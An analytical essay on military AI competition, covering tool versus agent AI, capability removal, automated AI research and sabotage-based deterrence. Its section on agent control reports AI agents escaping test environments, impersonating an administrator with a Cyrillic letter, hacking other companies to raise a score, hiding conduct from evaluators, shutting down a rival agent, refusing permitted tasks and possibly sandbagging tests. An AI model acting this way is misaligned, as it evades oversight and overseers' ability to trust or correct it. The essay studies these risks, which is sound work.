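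The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep replacing tools with agents because agents perform better. Their first advantage is speed. By Amdahl's law from computer engineering, if one step takes a share $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can make the system at most twice as fast.

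Suppose software takes 50 minutes to prepare a target file and an officer takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the officer cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50, which is hardly worth the risk. If better software prepares the file in 30 seconds and the check still takes 10 minutes, removing the officer cuts the total from 10.5 minutes to 30 seconds, making the process 21 times faster.

Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a player teams up with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly chose between moves the computers suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

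Branwen's second argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an air force wants to know how close a drone can get to a radar before the radar detects it. The distance is between 0 and 100 km, and the air force wants to know it to within 1 km. This would take about 100 evenly spaced test flights. If the system chooses each flight based on the last result, it can halve the uncertainty every time and needs only seven. But against an enemy radar, those seven flights would look like preparations for an attack.

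In theory, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. This proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and agents are hard to trust largely because they may not have learned this. Branwen accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk that someone hacks a whole drone fleet may slow the shift from tools to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

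A tool might even recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses every available resource, including the AI itself. Asked for the best way to defend an island, a planning tool might propose that it control the drones directly, because people could not coordinate them as quickly. It could propose this without having any ambitions of its own, and a general might well agree.

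Developers are already moving toward more agent-like AI for commercial reasons. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that laboratories want this because their customers do. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

### Drexler's bounded services

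The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) thinks that developers can get general abilities without building one general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can learn to do almost anything. It also produces agents, but they don't drive its progress.

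An air defence built this way might use one system to track aircraft, another to assign interceptors and a third to propose patrol routes. A fourth would look for flaws in the proposals before an officer chose one. Each would have a bounded job, with limited time and resources, and none would have the goal of winning the war. The systems could still use broad knowledge of the world. A translation program works better with knowledge of history and politics, and this knowledge doesn't give it any goal beyond translating.

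Drexler agrees with Branwen about fast decisions and expects competition to push militaries to automate missile guidance. In strategy, the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. If AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader loses little by taking time to choose between them. This fits a naval battle, where leaders can take days to decide whether to widen the war.

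The argument is weaker when time runs short. Drexler suggests that a leader in a hurry could look through a menu of good options and make "a quick, gut choice". That is uncomfortably close to how the officer in Gaza worked, spending 20 seconds on each target. The suggestion also assumes that the options are good and include waiting.

The more serious problem for a limited race is that Drexler expects the collection of services to reach superintelligent ability, though he aims to keep people in charge when it does. A state that followed his plan perfectly would keep human control but exceed the limit on capability, and its rivals would have as much to fear as before. The services could also build a dangerous general agent unless somebody prevented it. Drexler sees such unsafe development mainly as a risk from bad actors, but governments in an arms race already see each other as bad actors.

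### One general model, many bounded jobs

Branwen's prediction looks correct for the offices that run wars, since the Pentagon already uses many agents and is developing more to manage battles. Drexler was also partly right, since armed forces divide work into limited tasks. But in Drexler's scheme, developers optimise each component for its own job, whereas the Pentagon is taking general models from a few companies and giving copies different jobs through instructions and permissions.

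Only software settings keep these jobs narrow. An agent that fills in supply forms may run on the same model as one that searches for weaknesses in enemy networks, and an administrator could turn the first into the second in an afternoon. A rival cannot see the settings, so it cannot safely rely on them. The Pentagon also demands each new model within 30 days of release, so its agents gain every new general ability the companies develop, including those it has no particular use for.

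The AI in weapons is likely to remain narrower than the AI used to direct them. A cheap drone has little room for computers and batteries, and it can't depend on a radio link. But an army whose drones recognise only vehicles might still let a general model decide where to send them. Banning general AI from weapons would therefore not affect the most general systems in military use.

### Can developers take a capability out?

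A state could try to keep a general model's useful skills and remove the dangerous ones. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

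Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter to an attacker with only one way in. An attacker with two independent ways in would still succeed 96% of the time, compared with 99% without filtering. The technology site The Next Web reported that the previous model scored 33%, so filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

One likely reason is that hacking is mostly programming. A model that understands how software works can often figure out how it fails, even if it has never read an account of an attack. Another possible reason is that Moonshot's filter missed a good deal of material, and a single comparison can't separate the two explanations. Removing skill at AI research matters most for avoiding a singularity, but it may be even harder, because AI research is largely programming and mathematics.

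Developers can also leave the capability in and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. That did not work on the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, which was tested by Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI centre at NIST, the American standards institute. NIST reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

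Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't recall them or update their safeguards, and a government with its own records of cyberattacks could train the missing skills back in. The British institute estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by only four to seven months, and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to the news site The Decoder. A skill that one company removes may therefore appear in another developer's open model within a year.

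Drexler suggests a more drastic method, in which developers would return to an earlier version of a system and rebuild it, rewarding versions that learn well but take up very little space. Knowledge that doesn't help with learning would disappear, including anything the system could use to plan against people. Its users would then teach it only what each task requires. This might work for a missile seeker, but a campaign planner needs to know geography, politics and the enemy's habits, so its users would have to restore much of that knowledge.

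Moonshot wanted a weaker model because it was giving the model to strangers and did not want to extend the frontier of hacking ability. A military cyber command wants the 90.5% version and would probably pay more for a 95% version.

### Do today's agents stay under control?

If armed forces are going to use general agents anyway, a limited race depends on controlling those agents while they are still below superintelligence. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents had misbehaved, according to Fortune. Some agents had escaped the restricted environments meant to contain them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one case in which agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks together. They also impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter of the administrator's name with an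 almost identical Cyrillic one.

Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software as if it were a person. Some of the agents do seem to have been pursuing their assigned task, by means that nobody had approved. That would not be very reassuring in a war. Without disobeying any order, an agent told to enter a rival's supply network might go through a hospital or a nuclear command system if that were the easiest route.

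The cases are few compared with the number of tasks agents complete. But OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before announcing it, so the published cases are a poor guide to how often such cases occur.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against human intentions from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, its model Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent and hid some of its own conduct from evaluators. At other times it refused permitted tasks that it judged harmful, or tried to negotiate over them. These refusals may have been well meant, but a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do.

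More testing may not settle the matter. Anthropic also reported that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, and that they might do so more often than researchers can detect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model could deliberately do badly on a test to improve its chances of being used or to reduce monitoring. Armed forces have built their methods for accepting new equipment around machines, such as radars, that can't recognise a test.

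In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report.

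METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders will find it much harder to examine agents on classified military networks.

### When safety depends on weakness

An agent that attacks the wrong network does little harm if it isn't skilled enough to break in. If limited skill is the main thing keeping today's agents safe, the improvements that armed forces are paying for will make those agents more dangerous unless safety methods improve just as fast.

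A hypothetical example shows how fast monitoring would have to improve as agents become more capable. Suppose 100,000 military agents each do ten tasks a day, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent attempts something seriously harmful that nobody ordered. That makes 100 attempts a day. If the agents can carry out only 1% of these, and monitoring stops 90% of those, one attempt succeeds every ten days. If better agents could carry out half of their attempts, five would succeed every day with the same monitoring. To return to one success every ten days, monitoring would have to miss only one in 500 of the attempts that agents could carry out, instead of one in ten.

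Better training could also make harmful attempts rarer, and a more capable model may misunderstand its orders less often, so control won't necessarily get worse as AI improves. But METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Amodei, who heads the company, had already called in September for slower progress so that safety measures could catch up.

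An army can make up for some of this by restricting what its agents can access. An agent that schedules fuel deliveries can work well without a connection to weapons, and can pass its orders to a clerk. Cyber agents are much harder to restrict, because armed forces want them for their skill at getting past restrictions.

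## Would the search for a military edge lead to automated AI research?

An army that keeps its agents away from weapons will still want better agents, and so will its rivals. Any single improvement gives only a short lead, because rivals can copy it, steal it or find a countermeasure. To keep its lead, a state has to improve faster than its rivals can catch up, and the obvious way to do that is to automate the research with AI. If this reasoning is right, a limited race could turn into a race to superintelligence without anyone choosing it.

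### From automated research to a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done without any human work, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research 100 times as fast as a human. A state that ran 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

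A fast enough recursion could produce superintelligence, and with it a strategic monopoly. They think a slower recursion could still put the leader ahead of its rivals for years. The slower case matters more for the limited race, because it gives a government a reason to automate research even if it doesn't want to build a superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards, because nobody can repeatedly test its later stages without risking disaster. They still expect rivalry to push officials to accept a risk of 10% or more. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

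The enmity $e$ in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model helps explain the difference. Suppose a government values its own controlled success at 1, a rival's at $1 - e$, and a loss of control at 0. If the rival would otherwise succeed safely, the government does better by starting the recursion whenever the risk $x$ of losing control is below $e$. A government that considers a rival's victory 30% worse than its own would accept a risk of up to 30%. A government would stay within Compton's limit only if it were almost indifferent to who won.

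The result is worse if the government expects its rival to take the same gamble. Starting first is then worth $1 - x$ and letting the rival start is worth $(1 - x)(1 - e)$, so starting first is better unless disaster is certain. This assumes that whoever finishes first stops the other, and that hurrying doesn't add to the risk. It also depends on what the government believes about its rival. If the government had good evidence that the rival was holding back, it could compare the gamble with the present peace, which is much better than recursion by either side.

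### When does research speed itself up?

Even a million automated researchers could run out of easy discoveries. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if the number of chips stayed the same.

In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in six weeks, and later doublings come even faster. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much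 work as the one before.

Eth and Davidson express this with a number $r$, the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If $A$ is the level of the software and $R$ is that total, then in suitable units $A = R^r$. Once AI does all the research, the work done each month is proportional to $A$, so $R$ grows at a rate proportional to $A/R$. Software grows $r$ times as fast as $R$ in percentage terms, and $R = A^{1/r}$, so

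$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; \frac{A}{R} = A^{\,1 - 1/r}.$$

Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows:

| | $r = 2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
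| Time for ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

With $r = 2$, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days, and the equation gives infinitely good software after 41 months. Physical limits would stop this growth before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limits lie just above human ability, because humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

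The 12-month start is only an illustration. In early 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes one month and $r$ is 0.7, so that each doubling takes longer than the last. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think the leading systems were already improving roughly that fast, counting new chips as well as new software. But this improvement would need no new chips, and would start from machines that could already do everything an AI researcher does. Even if progress might slow the following year, a rival would have little reason to relax.

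### Is $r$ above or below one?

Researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put it at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure efficiency and largely leave out new abilities, such as holding a conversation, so Eth and Davidson raised their guess for AI software to between 1 and 4.

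They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because AI researchers had been getting more computing power every year. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may have come from running more and larger experiments. The low end of the revised range matches the right-hand column of the table and the high end matches the left-hand column, so the evidence allows either a long slowdown or an explosion.

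Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, added estimates of the initial speed-up and of the distance to the limits of software. They put the chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten at about 20%. These figures come from a model whose inputs are judgments, but they make a burst of a few years' progress more plausible than a leap to the limits of physics. A few years' progress could be enough to gain a military edge over a rival with an ageing submarine fleet.

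### Can researchers replace computing power?

The largest uncertainty about $r$ is how much a million artificial researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. Economists often describe such problems with a formula like

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $Y$ is research output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is computing power for experiments, and $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other. Start with both at 1 and multiply the labour by 100. If $\rho$ is 0.5, output rises about thirtyfold. If $\rho$ is $-1$, it doesn't quite double, and it never will, however many researchers the state adds, because they are all waiting for the same chips.

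Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. In one version of their analysis, it could do so easily. In the other, where they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it could hardly do so at all. Four companies over about a decade provide too little data to tell which result is right, and the answer could determine whether an intelligence explosion happens.

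Eth and Davidson point out several ways to do research with fewer chips. One is to experiment on small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also find mistakes before running an experiment, and stop it as soon as they had the important result. Training a new model can take months, but that time might also shrink. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more powerful. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

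### Factories and procurement

The slowest steps towards a military advantage happen outside the laboratory. Fearon's point that people still have to build factories and train units for wonder weapons applies to anything an automated researcher might design. Chip factories are also slow to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

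Weapons take even longer. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that major American weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. If design accounted for four of those years and AI eliminated them, the other eight would still be needed for contracts, factory tooling, flight tests and crew training. AI could shorten some of these too, but a missile would still have to be built before it could be tested.

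These delays make a sudden strategic monopoly less likely, but they do little to slow software. The Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of its release, so a breakthrough in automated research could reach its cyber units and intelligence analysts more than a decade before it led to a new ship. The first large advantage would probably be in hacking, where rivals would also have the most trouble detecting it.

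### How much had laboratories automated by late 2026?

By late 2026, AI was doing most of the programming at some laboratories but was much less reliable at research as a whole. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

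OpenAI says that humans remain central to its research, but that could change quickly. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest step in a process limits its overall speed. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go less than twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, if there were enough chips. A laboratory could therefore seem only moderately faster until shortly before its human researchers stopped mattering much.

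The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the investigators spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

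Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing it might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

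Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as AI roughly doubling the fastest earlier pace. Before its stock market listing, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

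That extrapolation draws a large conclusion from one company's results on tasks with clear answers. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that gains in mathematics and coding might not carry over to messier work, and cite a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But recent forecasts have been too cautious. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The end of the decade seems a safer guess for full automation than the end of 2027, but a government shouldn't plan on having that long.

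AI laboratories are automating research to keep up with each other, and they would have done so without military demand. Military rivalry is mainly a reason not to slow down.

### The proposals to slow the loop

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but didn't demand an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

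A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training in response. But when one company pauses, the others can catch up, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the title.

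On 30 November, Amodei proposed, among other measures, that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Researchers would use the time to test the model and improve security. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own frontier models for research on their successors, except for safety work.

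The comparison with a control rod makes sense in Eth and Davidson's model. If each new generation doubles the software, $r$ is 2, and progress stops during a three-month wait, the first five doublings take 15, 11.5, 9, 7.2 and 6 months instead of 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3. The wait adds a quarter to the first doubling but doubles the length of the fifth, and no doubling can take less than three months. In practice the wait would slow progress less than this, because older models could keep working during it and a company could make each generation a bigger jump.

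Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The plan therefore includes tighter controls on chip exports to China. These are needed because the American lead, by Amodei's estimate, is rarely more than six to 12 months. With two new generations a year, 90-day waits could delay progress by up to six months annually. If China didn't slow down too, even a 12-month lead might last only two years.

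David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while makers of small custom models cannot (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). His objection to audits and risk assessments is reasonable if Congress applies them broadly. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply to frontier models that few startups could afford to train.

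The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported that in September Sacks had also told the laboratories to "go ahead" and slow down voluntarily, since they set the pace themselves. Anthropic has partly done so, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's restraint evidently did not slow Google, which is the best argument for a law.

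Sacks's objection about China is harder to answer. He told CBS News that "they will race ahead" if the United States paused (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times described the same call as an attempt to preserve American hegemony (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Each side suspects that the proposal would help the other, and they are unlikely to both be right. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

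### AI weapons without automated AI research

A state could forbid automated AI research and still use AI in its drones, supply lines and war plans, and even to design aircraft. But its AI would then improve much more slowly.

If automation doubles the pace of progress, as METR's central estimate suggests, a state that doesn't automate its research will fall behind an equally advanced rival that does by a year's worth of ordinary progress every year. An American lead of six to 12 months would disappear in as many months if China automated its research and the United States didn't. If the rival's progress kept accelerating, the gap would widen faster.

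That lag would matter much more for some military uses than for others. A ship that takes 12 years to arrive loses little if its planning software is a year old, and many units haven't learned to use the software they already have. In hacking, a year's lag could be disastrous, judging by the jump in skill between two generations of Moonshot's models. A state that gave up automated research would have to put much more effort into repairing its own networks, and might have to accept that its rival was better at breaking into other networks.

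How much the state would lose by restricting automated AI research also depends on how much it bans. Banning all AI help with AI research would be a very large sacrifice. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. A narrower rule could let AI write code and run experiments while people chose the research directions and approved every large training run. The state would then keep most of today's gains but give up the much larger ones that might come from removing people entirely.

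Human approval can become a formality in a laboratory, as it did in Gaza. The rule would therefore need limits that work even when nobody is paying attention, such as a minimum time between generations of AI or a cap on the computing power that AI agents may use for research.

Such a rule would also have to bind companies. If only the Pentagon gave up automated AI research, it would lose almost nothing, because it would still receive models that automated research had produced elsewhere. Chinese planners would see no restraint in that. They might begin to hold back if Washington limited the laboratories themselves, but only if they could tell that the limits were working. This would be hard to check, because the research happens inside datacentres that look the same from outside whatever software they run.

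## Can the threat of sabotage hold rivals below superintelligence?

A government that cannot confirm that its rival is limiting AI research might rely on its ability to sabotage that research. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the most developed plan for letting states compete in military AI while keeping them from superintelligence. Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

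Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat of sabotage at projects that could bring a strategic monopoly. They advise competing hard below that threshold, and want the United States to make more of its own drones and to bring AI into military command with a human backstop.

Competing in military AI and threatening to sabotage superintelligence projects are meant to support each other. Better drones and planning software protect a state against ordinary defeat, so it has less reason to gamble on superintelligence. A state that falls behind in drones can leave its rival's drone programme alone because its nuclear deterrent still protects it, but it could not safely ignore a project that might overcome that deterrent. This assumes that states can tell the two kinds of project apart.

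### Going up the ladder

The lowest rung of the escalation ladder is espionage, which a government uses to find out whether a rival's AI threatens it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to MAIM's critics, that intelligence agencies need little justification for such spying.

Covert sabotage comes next. It can delay a project while letting both governments pretend that nothing has happened. An open cyberattack shows that the attacker is willing to go further. Above that come physical strikes on datacentres, which Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. At the top, the attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

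The top rung involves a different kind of deterrence. David Abecassis distinguishes denial from punishment in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Denial makes the forbidden project likely to fail, while punishment makes the state behind the project regret it even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable, but only if it works nearly every time.

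Abecassis doubts that covert sabotage would hold rivals below superintelligence. Developers who notice a spoiled training run can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams usually sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. These were only a few games, but they suggest that covert sabotage delays projects without stopping them.

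The options short of a missile strike may also disappear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently:

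| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the response** | A nuclear attack | A project that seems to be nearing a strategic monopoly |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What the other side stands to lose** | Its cities | Its AI project, and perhaps much more |
| **What must survive for the threat to work** | Nuclear forces that can retaliate | The ability to sabotage the rival |

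A formal model shows why the timing matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear stand-off. In the stand-off, a first strike costs $I$ to launch. With probability $\pi$ it disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth $V$, and otherwise the attacker suffers destruction $D$. Waiting costs nothing, because the other side is deterred too. Striking therefore pays only if the prize is worth more than

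$$V^* = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If $I$ is 1, $D$ is 100 and a strike has a 10% chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than 910 to justify a strike, about nine times the damage from a nuclear war, and hardly any leader would attack under those conditions.

The model assumes that whichever state reaches AGI first dominates the other completely, so waiting is dangerous. If a state would lose 80 by waiting, the threshold in the same formula falls from 910 to 110. If it would lose more than 91, it would attack even with no prize.

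MAIM is meant to make waiting safe again. A state can put off an attack as long as it is confident that it could still stop its rival next month. If it sees the rival moving computers underground or closing the gaps that the first state's spies depend on, it may decide to attack while it still can. The assumption of complete dominance is extreme. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, 2026) uses another mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence rather than to pre-emption.

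Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That is a weak precedent for attacking China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer one dates from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's own nuclear programme and raised the idea of joint action with Moscow. They held back even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

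### Would anyone see it coming?

A state has to notice a bid for superintelligence before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that a state would notice. Spies can count chips and datacentres, but a better algorithm may matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal the means of building it.

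The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the first problem. Its R1 model of January 2025 performed well at much lower cost than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms, and it surprised senior American officials. Arnold also describes the opposite error, in which American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence.

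Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and they are right that states would fear and misread each other even without MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would decide whether to attack based on what they see, so bad intelligence is a bigger problem for MAIM than for a strategy without attacks. They also propose that states be more transparent with each other, which would help if governments agreed to it.

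Events in 2026 have strengthened Arnold's objection. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a rough estimate of how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same estimate from stolen messages and satellite images, then decide whether to risk a war based on it.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a red line at a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state engineering the next generation of AI on their own. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because the step from permitted work, such as AIs that write software by themselves, to a decisive weapon might be very short. A state could also approach the line in increments too small to justify an attack. If AI's contribution to research grew by 5% a month, no single month would look alarming, but after two years it would be more than three times as large.

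Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a fully automated research effort taking months or years, not days, to reach superintelligence. But a few months may not be enough for sabotage to work. Suppose a government needs two months to be confident of what its spies have found, one month to decide and two months to work up the escalation ladder. It would have seven months to spare if the rival needed a year, but a rival that needed only four months would finish before the government reached the upper rungs. The evidence on automated research allows for either case.

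They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond to an attack of a given size. This is a good answer to critics who think deterrence needs an exact threshold. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia can't be sure what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but is still deterred from sending more.

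The comparison is less helpful when progress is gradual. A power grid failure would be obvious, but there is no clear date on which AI-assisted research becomes automated research. A rival that waited for full automation before acting would have let nearly all the preparatory work go ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in the worst case, the first acts of sabotage would show where the line is. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. Each claim is plausible, but they don't fit together well. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but a government can't learn from it which rival objects or what would satisfy that rival. If the engineers blame a software fault, the government learns nothing.

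Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. This would make MAIM easier to enforce, because factories and buildings are far easier to watch than research. But armed forces use those chips too, so a limit tight enough to rule out superintelligence might also rule out much of the military AI that a limited race permits, which would defeat part of MAIM's purpose.

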